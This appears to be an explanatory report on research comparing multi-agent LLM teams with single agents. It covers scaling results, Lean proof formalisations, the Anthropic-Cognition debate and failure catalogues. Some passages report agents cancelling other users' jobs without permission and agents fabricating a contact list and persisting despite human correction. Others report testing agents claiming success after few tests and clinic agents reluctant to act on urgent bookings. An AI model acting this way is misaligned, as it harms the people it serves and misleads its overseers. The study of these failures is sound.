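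A layout's error amplification also had no significant effect on its success once the statistical model accounted for other factors (p = 0.66). It mattered only in combination with the single agent's success rate, with high-amplification layouts doing worse on tasks that one agent could already do well. The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 do not show that an orchestrator prevents three-quarters of a team's failures, though it may still be worth having as a check.

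### Tests by other researchers

In all six of the original task sets, the agent works without talking to a user, whereas many commercial agents talk to customers. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. The agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a second agent that looked up and changed records, and a third that advised on company policy. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations with six mostly small models and capped the number of tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent had used.

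The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company and tied in the other. On average, it scored 28 percentage points lower. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens. The policy adviser was supposed to prevent wrongful changes to customers' records, but the team made about as many as the single agent.

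Part of this may be due to one bad design. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and when it ordered a change to records, the second agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi planned to fix this and rerun the whole experiment, but did not. The choice of simulated customer also mattered, since a different one turned the tied case into a 10-point win for the team. So the experiment is good evidence against assuming that the 45% rule applies to customer service, but weaker evidence against teams in general.

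Yang and Shi also point out a problem with any test of the rule. The single agent's score counts twice, as the baseline and in calculating the team's gain. Random variation in that score will make teams seem to help low-scoring agents and hurt high-scoring ones, so the data will appear to support the rule even if the rule is false. When they measured each model's ability on separate tasks to avoid this, they could not tell whether stronger models gained less from a team.

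Two other comparisons favour the single agent. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Lin (2026) tested six team designs and a single agent on ten benchmarks, all with GPT-4.1. One team design scored about as well as the single agent, and the other five scored between 2.6 and 11.3 points lower and cost more. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* simulated decisions for a Mars rover, comparing one agent that had all the information with a team of specialist agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The single agent was at least as accurate and used far fewer tokens.

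These experiments used models that were already weaker than the best available. For stronger models, the best evidence is Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?*, which compared single agents with teams on a coding benchmark in October 2026. It used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Of the four differences in score, only the one for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Since the budgets were unequal, Vals AI suggests that anyone considering a team should also consider paying for more reasoning by one agent.

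### Why a message cannot add information

There is a theoretical reason to expect these results. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M a message that another agent writes from C. Then

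I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

I(Y; C) is the mutual information between Y and C, which is how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality means that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. Suppose a worker agent reads a supplier's contract and reports that the price can rise once a year. If it leaves out a clause that caps the rise at 3%, the orchestrator cannot recover the cap from the report.

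The same argument applies to errors. A single agent that has C could write the message M itself and then make the same decision the team would have made from it. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than the team's.

"Can possibly achieve" matters here because the argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. Real models miss things, especially in long inputs. The argument also assumes that M comes only from C. A worker that runs a test or opens another document brings in new information, though a single agent with the same tools could do the same.

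Sometimes an organisation has to keep information separate, for instance because different people's agents hold different private details. When it can pool the information, one agent with all of it does seem to have an advantage. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of people who shared a resource such as a budget. In all four settings, the group did better with one agent serving everyone than with a separate agent for each person.

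Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require several linked facts. They compared one model answering in a single pass with five team designs, under caps of 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. None of the systems used tools, so this tested reasoning and not agents in the full sense. The table gives average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

| Cap on thinking tokens | One model | Best team design |
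|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the result at 100 tokens because neither system can reason usefully with so few. At 10,000 tokens the single model and the team are almost equally accurate, so there is little reason to think from this experiment that a team is less accurate when computation is plentiful. But the single model often used less of its allowance than the team did. On one set of questions with a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of between 217 and 286 thinking tokens alone and between 483 and 565 as a team.

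Both systems correctly answered 265 of the 1,175 questions in that set. Only the single model was right on another 124, and only the team on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes led it to an answer the single model did not consider, but the team also tended to drift away from the question. On 23 of the 124 questions that only the single model got right, the team had written down the correct answer along the way but left it out of its final response.

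Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when a model cannot use its context perfectly. They replaced random words in the text with other random words. With 30% of the words replaced, the single model was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, the team was clearly better. Blanking out words had a similar effect. But when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, the single model stayed ahead throughout. A team can evidently help when one model cannot make good use of its input, but few organisations give their agents text this badly damaged.

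### Long jobs

A long history is a more realistic reason for an agent to use its context poorly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models the choice between a single agent and a chain of agents. The single agent becomes less accurate at each step as its history grows. In a chain, each agent starts fresh, but every handoff may lose something the next agent needs.

In their main example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Its chance of an error is about 1% on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the 100th. These figures are illustrative, not measured. They imply that a single agent would check 20 transactions without an error about 57% of the time. Four agents checking five transactions each would do so about 71% of the time if 2% of handoffs lost something essential, but only 55% of the time if 10% did. Splitting the work helps more on longer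 jobs, because each new agent starts again at the low error rate. With 50 transactions and 2% of handoffs losing something essential, the single agent would succeed about 6% of the time and the chain of agents about 41%.

Anchan and Sen then measured both drawbacks for one real model on a task of this kind, and predicted from the results that handing over to another agent every five steps would start to beat a single agent at around 10 transactions. They tested ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the chain of agents did better each time, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. They did not test shorter ledgers, so the figure of around 10 remains a prediction.

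This is good evidence that short contexts help, but a single agent can have them too. If the harness replaces the old part of the history with a summary, the agent also works from a shorter context, and it loses details as a team does. A firm whose agent gets worse on long jobs could therefore try better summaries before it builds a team.

The length of the history also helps explain an apparent contradiction. Kim and colleagues found that teams did badly on sequential tasks, while *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that a team's benefit grows with a task's depth, meaning the length of reasoning it requires. The crafting task had only three steps, so a single agent had hardly any history to lose track of.

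A further difference lies in how the two studies count computation. In the mathematical model behind the result on depth, as Anchan and Sen describe it, each agent gets a step right with probability σ, so a single agent completes d steps with probability σ^d. In the team, N agents attempt every step, and an aggregator picks the right answer with probability r if at least one of them has it. The team's chance is

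[r(1 − (1 − σ)^N)]^d

With σ = 0.9, three agents and r = 0.98, the team completes a 10-step task 81% of the time and the single agent 35% of the time. For 20 steps, the figures are 65% and 12%, so the team's relative advantage grows with the number of steps. But the team also makes at least three times as many attempts, and the single agent gets no extra computation to match. The result also depends on the aggregator's ability to recognise a right answer, and the team's advantage disappears if r falls to 0.9.

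### Broad jobs

Breadth is a more promising reason to use a team. The study of task complexity defines breadth as the range of abilities a task requires. It finds that teams gain from breadth too, though less than from depth. In practice, a broad task often involves finding many separate things. *WideSeek-R1* (2026) trained an orchestrator and its subagents together for this kind of search. The team used a model with 4 billion parameters and did about as well as a single agent using a model with 671 billion. Its results kept improving as the number of parallel subagents increased. However, the training explains some of the team's performance, since the larger model had not been trained for this kind of search in the same way.

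A team's results depend as much on how the work is divided as on whether it can be divided. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automated team frameworks did worse than repeated sampling from one model in almost every case, and often cost more than ten times as much. But on one task that required a lot of reading, an expert-designed division of labour raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

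Letting agents coordinate their own search can also change what they find without reducing the number of tokens they use per finding. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of research by Anthropic, describes a search for security flaws in open-source software. On the same parts of the code, agents that coordinated and agents that worked separately used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But the two groups found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common. A company that wants to find as many flaws as possible might therefore run both.

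Teams look best when the limit is time rather than computation. In *Agensh* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had six hours for each of five demanding software tasks. One agent passed 19.3% of the final tests on average, 8 agents passed 20.7%, and 128 agents passed 28.8%. The larger teams also reached a given score sooner, which may be worth the money for a firm with a same-day deadline. But 128 agents can use many times as much computation in six hours as one agent, so the experiment does not show what a single agent would have achieved with the same computing budget and more time.

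## What have very large agent teams achieved, and what made it possible?

The most striking results from large agent teams come from mathematics. In the second half of 2026, two companies used such teams to formalise famous proofs, which means rewriting them in a language that a computer can check, in this case Lean. A proof written for people skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before.

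### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected its formalisation to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete formalisation that dozens of its Claude agents had written in 11 days. The agents produced about 6 billion output tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the number of lines in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

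The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that its researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), Peng's laboratory at Columbia, describes the central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

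Suppose an agent can't prove statement A directly but sees that A would follow from B and C. It posts B and C as new statements and proves that together they imply A. Other agents can look up which statements still need a proof and pick one. Once B and C both have proofs, A is proved too. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results to reuse.

An agent can build on a result before anyone has proved it, so the team could work on the argument out of order. The proof starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem and later switches from the prime number 3 to the prime number 5. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* shows that the agents had proved the switch by day 2 but were still working on Langlands–Tunnell on day 5. Sequential work suited teams badly in Kim and colleagues' Minecraft tasks, where an agent couldn't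 craft a wall before someone had the blocks. In a proof, the next step needs only the statement of the previous result, which can be written down at the start.

If B is false, everything built on it is wasted, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. They caught several false ones early.

People wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, for example by asking for one major result to be finished soon. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who is working on his own formalisation of the theorem, compiled the code and ran a separate checking program on it. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he confirms that the proof checks out but says it tells mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem, because it follows the early literature. He was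 impressed that AI agents could formalise thousands of pages of literature in 11 days.

### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

Anthropic then repeated the job without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long.

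One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them. It told the helpers to expect work from the lead and check with it if a task was unclear. Anthropic gave no other guidance on how to organise the team, though the harness sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time remained.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with no internet access. The agents shared a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Anthropic chose a type of database that can handle 1,000 agents writing to it at once. The proofs went into a shared code repository. An agent wrote a proof in its own branch, a separate working copy, and tested it with Lean. It then submitted the proof to the main version, where a grading program checked it again.

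The separate machines were necessary because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. In more than half of the 100-agent runs, memory, disk space or processing capacity ran out, and the researchers had to stop or restart the run.

The two runs don't show that 1,000 agents are more efficient than a few dozen, because the second team had a newer model and a head start. Anthropic gave it the theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, along with the definitions they use and a one-sentence sketch of the route. The team also received 47 lemmas, or smaller results, that the first team had already proved. Much of the work of deciding how to divide the problem was therefore done before the second run began.

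The second team had at least ten times as many agents as the first but produced tokens only about three times as fast (70 million an hour, compared with 23 million), which suggests that many of its 1,000 agents spent much of their time waiting. The helpers may have been waiting for Lean to check their files or for the lead to give them work.

The large team clearly saved time. At 100 tokens per second, a single agent would take about 230 days to write 2 billion tokens, and in 28.7 hours it could write only about 10 million. A single agent might need fewer tokens because it would have nobody to coordinate with, but to finish in the same time it would have to do the work with one two-hundredth as many. But at the list price of $40 per million output tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the second run's output would cost about $80,000, and the text that the agents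 read would cost extra.

These projects are better evidence of capability than of reliability. Both successes came after failed or interrupted attempts, and two finished proofs give little indication of how often such a team would succeed.

### The longest proof in mathematics

In October 2026 Axiom Math released a computer-checked version of an even larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the project produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

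The agents started from a blueprint of the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published alongside the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The project found a problem in a published argument for one of the major component theorems and had to take a different route.

A smaller project on the same classification gives a rare measurement of how much parallel work speeds up a system. *AI写下近百万行代码* (韩扬眉, 2026) describes a system from a team led by Tsinghua University that runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes to shared results one at a time. It worked 4.2 times as fast as it did without parallel tasks. The system also records failed approaches so that it doesn't repeat them.

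### Why proofs suit large teams

In all of these projects, the work could be divided into thousands of parts, the agents shared a record of progress, and a machine checked every result. The checking seems to be the most important. The final proof in the first Fermat run uses 29,511 theorems. If agents got each one right 99.9% of the time and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. Lean rejects a wrong proof before the mistake can reach the theorems that depend on it, so the agents only have to try again. They also don't need to vote, because if 99 agents fail to prove a statement and one succeeds, Lean accepts the valid proof.

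Once Lean has accepted a proof, other agents can also use the result without knowing how it was reached, so agents have to pass on much less information when they hand over work.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what people think it means, so a team could define a term wrongly and prove something irrelevant. This error is easy to rule out for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement fits on one line and a program confirmed that it matches Mathlib's version. The classification needs more care, because its statement includes a long list of groups that someone has to define correctly.

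Lean also does not check whether a proof is readable or easy to maintain. Anthropic acknowledges that its first proof is not in a form that Mathlib would accept, and Buzzard found that it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib itself. This matters little for a proof that only needs to be correct, but a great deal for software that a company has to maintain for years.

### Software, where the checks are partial

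Software tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test, but some projects can be checked almost as thoroughly as mathematics. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. A compiler is easier to check than most software because one can use it to build existing programs and see whether they work.

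The programming-tool company Cursor found that a shared codebase isn't enough to organise a team. When its agents had no assigned roles, none of them took on big, complex tasks. They made small, safe changes that wouldn't conflict with other agents' changes, and rarely used the tool that let them wait for another agent to finish. Cursor then separated the roles, with a planner to set out the approach and an executor responsible for carrying it out.

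There is little good evidence on how large a software team should be. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library management system. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of around eight, a size they call the empirical optimum.

But an organisation pays for all the tokens, and the total kept rising as the teams grew. Suppose one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents use 60,000 each. The average per agent falls by 40%, but the application now takes 480,000 tokens. The measure also leaves out software quality and build time, so the result gives no reason to prefer a team of eight to a single agent.

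### The dispute between Anthropic and Cognition

A public argument over whether to build agent teams at all began in June 2025, when two companies published apparently opposite advice a day apart. Yan (2025) wrote *Don't Build Multi-Agents* for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. His example is a team that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. The agent making the background misreads its task and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, while the agent making the bird produces one that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine the two.

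Giving both agents the full instructions would prevent the misreading, but Yan thought a deeper problem would remain. No instructions cover everything, so each agent has to make some choices itself, such as the visual style, without seeing what the other has chosen. Yan recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence, with a second model to summarise its history if the job is very long.

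Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a centralised team in which a lead agent directs subagents that search the web in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed, while the team divided up the task and succeeded.

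Much of the 90.2% gain may come from extra computation, since the comparison did not hold the number of tokens equal. By Anthropic's figures, a team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent about 4 times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

The early versions also failed in the way Yan described. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits.

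The two companies disagreed less than the titles suggest. Yan was writing mainly about agents that produce something together, while Anthropic's subagents only read and reported. Agents that write parts of the same program can spoil each other's work, unlike agents that read different web pages. Anthropic also thought most coding was a poor fit for agent teams, because less of the work can be done in parallel.

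Both have since moderated their positions. Cognition says in *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) that teams work best when one agent does all the writing and the others advise or review. Its reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. Cognition doesn't say how many bugs the reviewer misses, so these figures show that a second look is useful but not how dependable the result is.

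The reviewer works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's history. This is compatible with Yan's earlier advice to share everything, because a reviewer that changes nothing can't make choices that conflict with the coding agent's. Cognition now also sells a version in which a managing Devin divides a large task among other Devins. Making this coherent took considerable work, partly because managing agents gave instructions as if the others had the same context. Yan still considers unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction", and he points out that the famous large coding projects, including a compiler and a web browser, had a simple success criterion that a program could verify, which most real software lacks.

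As Anthropic has built larger agent teams, its advice on using them has become more cautious. Its *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) says that some organisations spent months on elaborate teams before finding that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well. In Anthropic's own tests, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for equivalent tasks. When it split software work among a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Anthropic recommends giving one agent all the work that needs the same background knowledge, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. A separate agent can then run the tests, although such agents often run only one or two before reporting success.

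Anthropic's coding product now includes agent teams. *Claude Code Swarms* describes each team as having a lead, a shared task list that records which tasks depend on others, and a mailbox that lets agents message each other directly. The 1,000-agent Fermat run had a similar setup.

That run had hundreds of agents writing at once, which Yan advised against, but it doesn't refute his argument, because the formal statements specified in advance everything one agent needed to know about another's result. The Flappy Bird team had no such statements, and no program could have detected that the bird and the background didn't match.

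### What a business can copy

Most businesses can copy the division of work and the common record. The firm with 400 supplier contracts could list them in a database, let each agent claim one, and see which ones remain. But no program can confirm that an agent has interpreted a price clause correctly, so a person has to check the important answers.

The Japanese internet company Rakuten seems to have run into this limit. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story, says that Rakuten's agents close issues roughly ten times faster, but that "adding more agents doesn't add judgment" and progress increasingly depends on people. The tenfold figure is marketing, but the second point is more credible because it doesn't help Anthropic sell more agents. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes to check each contract, checking all 400 will take 100 hours, no matter how many agents read them.

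## Why do agents fail to work together?

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could rely on each other's results because a program checked every one. In most teams, agents have to rely on what other agents write without such a check. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the first large catalogue of the failures that result. It draws on 1,642 traces, the records of agents' messages and actions, from seven open-source agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. The teams failed between 41% and 87% of the time, depending on the team and the task.

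### Fourteen kinds of failure

Six experts first read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and named the problems as they found them, without a preset list of failures. Three experts then labelled the same traces separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed (κ = 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the full set. In a test against the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures they had found, and 83% of the failures it reported matched theirs.

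| Group | Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
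| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking only partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

Reid and colleagues cite the middle group as evidence that about a third of team failures are failures of coordination. That is probably too high, because the group includes failures that a single agent can also have, such as acting against its own reasoning or drifting off its task. Only two failures in the group, ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of the total.

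Some failures of teamwork, however, are classed as verification failures. One team wrote a chess program that compiled and passed its reviews but was unusable, because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. The catalogue has no single-agent runs for comparison, so it can't show how many failures come from using a team.

Cemri and colleagues argue that many of the failures come from a team's design rather than its model. They tested this on ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The original version completed 8 of 32 programming tasks. It completed 11 with clearer roles, which stopped junior agents from ending discussions. It completed 13 with another redesign, which sent work back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review.

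The five extra tasks could be partly luck, and the redesigned company still failed most of the 32. A second system, which solves school mathematics problems, also had mixed results. With GPT-4, better instructions raised its success rate from about 85% to 90%, but dividing the work among three specialist agents made no clear difference. With GPT-4o, each change raised the rate to about 89%.

These models are old, so the frequencies are a poor guide to how often today's agents fail. Later studies have retested some findings, and the one about poor checking has held up well. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the catalogue to three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B.

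*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked for different people or organisations, and each had private documents and tools. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The research came largely from Salesforce, which promises better results from built-in review loops in its marketing.

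### What goes wrong at a handoff

Cemri and colleagues attribute many communication failures to agents failing to work out what other agents know and need. Reid and colleagues list several forms this can take, all of which could occur in a single insurance claim.

Suppose a customer's kitchen pipe bursts on 3 March, when her house has been empty for 40 days. She finds the damage on 20 March and reports it the same day, with a builder's estimate of £4,200. Her policy excludes leaks in a house that has been empty for more than 30 days. An intake agent takes her report and sends an assessment agent this note:

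"Burst pipe in kitchen, 20 March, repairs about £2,400. Photos attached. Looks straightforward, please process."

The amount is wrong because the intake agent swapped two digits. The date is that of the report, but the assessment agent may take it for the day the pipe burst. The note also omits that the house was empty, which is the fact that decides the claim. The assessment agent could ask, but it may instead assume that somebody was living there, as is usually the case. The goal has also changed from deciding whether the policy covers the damage to processing a payment.

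In a structured handoff, the sending agent fills in a fixed set of fields, and a program checks them before the next agent receives them. For this claim, the first attempt might look like this:

| Field | Value | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Policy number | HH-20417 | Matches a current policy |
| Date of damage | (blank) | Rejected |
| Date reported | 20 March | Valid |
| Amount claimed | £2,400 | Rejected: the estimate gives £4,200 |
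| Documents | Estimate, two photographs | Files open |
| Decision needed | Does the policy cover the damage? | Valid |

The intake agent now has to find the date of the damage and correct the amount before it can pass on the claim. The last field also shows the assessment agent the original question. Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs among the most effective controls for a team inside one organisation. They quote GitHub engineers who blamed unreliable handoffs on missing structure rather than the models' ability.

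But the form has no field for whether the house was empty, so the insurer would still pay a claim that its policy excludes. Someone has to foresee which facts will matter. False values can also pass the checks, such as when the intake agent wrongly enters 20 March as the date of damage. A box for free-text notes would let agents record unexpected facts, but it would bring back the ambiguity that the fields were meant to remove.

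Rules can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested handoffs that shortened a record while keeping its fields. In 20 of 72 cases, a restriction on what the next agent could do was no longer in force afterwards, although no agent then did anything forbidden. *Maat* (2026) proposes one possible check, which is to compare details across successive handoffs to detect whether an agent has ignored what it received.

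A form also can't help if an agent never contacts the one that has the information. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often asked nobody for help unless their instructions named a document that another agent held. In one legal task, the lead agent listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet as "not provided", but it had never contacted the agents that had them.

Gradual drift is harder to catch because each step can look reasonable. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one made up a contact list of 93 people and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, even though people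 repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

### When each person has a separate agent

The insurer's two agents work for the same company, but Paliskara and colleagues simulated groups of people whose requests competed for something they shared. These groups did better with one agent for everyone than with one agent per person. Some of the teams of agents could exchange messages and others couldn't. The researchers created 77 scenarios, usually ran each one 20 times per arrangement, and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

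The scenarios came from four settings:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million.
- Four programmers wanted their fixes merged into shared code before a deadline, and there wasn't time to merge them all.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. To succeed, an agent had to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient in time and rebook the other patient.
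- Between 4 and 16 people shared a food order or a booking, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of medication.

The table shows the results for two models in the first three settings, with teams that could exchange messages. For computing and code, the percentages are the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value, and for the clinic they are success rates.

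| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code merges | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, a single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as a team did. Without messages, teams rarely honoured it, and they achieved only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) of the best possible result with the computing budget. But at the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81.0%, compared with 69.5%), though the agents could still read shared notes about the patients.

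The results were poor partly because many agents in large teams did nothing. With the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 82% to 25%.

Other agents were too forceful. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other people's jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such takeovers usually had better group results, so a company that looked only at total output might not notice that some employees' agents were cancelling colleagues' work. With shared orders, at least one agent acted against the special request in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, for example by removing the requested item.

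### Why the remedies differed

With the computing budget, no agent seemed to take responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value made teams of four and eight better than the single agent, but not teams of sixteen. Priorities were also the problem with the code merges, but Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if they knew the release manager's order of priority.

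At the clinic, the agents were too reluctant to move routine appointments. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or advice instead, and Opus 5 agents often booked a later day. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. This raised the success rate to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both rates are higher than the single agent's, but the single agent apparently didn't have these instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that a team is better.

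With shared orders, the main problem was timing. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message was in its context at that point in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases to test remedies. With Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded on a plain rerun and 47.4% when only a lead agent could place the order. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

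Even when people can pool their information, using one agent for everyone isn't always practical, because its job gets harder as the group grows. In *Org-Agent* (2026), an ordinary single agent's score fell by 1.75 points per additional user on a queueing task and by 4.58 points on a meeting task, although the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model.

Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of their scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running each one once with an Opus 5 team takes about 3.4 billion tokens, so few organisations will be able to repeat the full experiment.

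### When agents build something together

Some of the same problems arise when agents share code. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository.

With 80 agents, a team running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and one running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few ended up in the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Teams running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

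All the games were bad. They had baffling interfaces and ran at unplayable speeds. Assigning roles or making one agent the chief executive made little difference, although having a lead agent did make a difference in the computing experiment. That may be because ranking jobs by value is easier than recognising a good game.

Agents running on the same model also get in each other's way by making the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. Each tried to get its jobs through by checking the system up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

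Agents did better at searching for security flaws, where one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. In the search mentioned earlier, 45 agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools, and some specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

### Which failures can better models remove?

The game experiment suggests that newer models can avoid some failures, such as piling up conflicting changes. But Cemri and colleagues expect that better models will not be enough. Agents have difficulty working together when they have different information or serve people who want different things.

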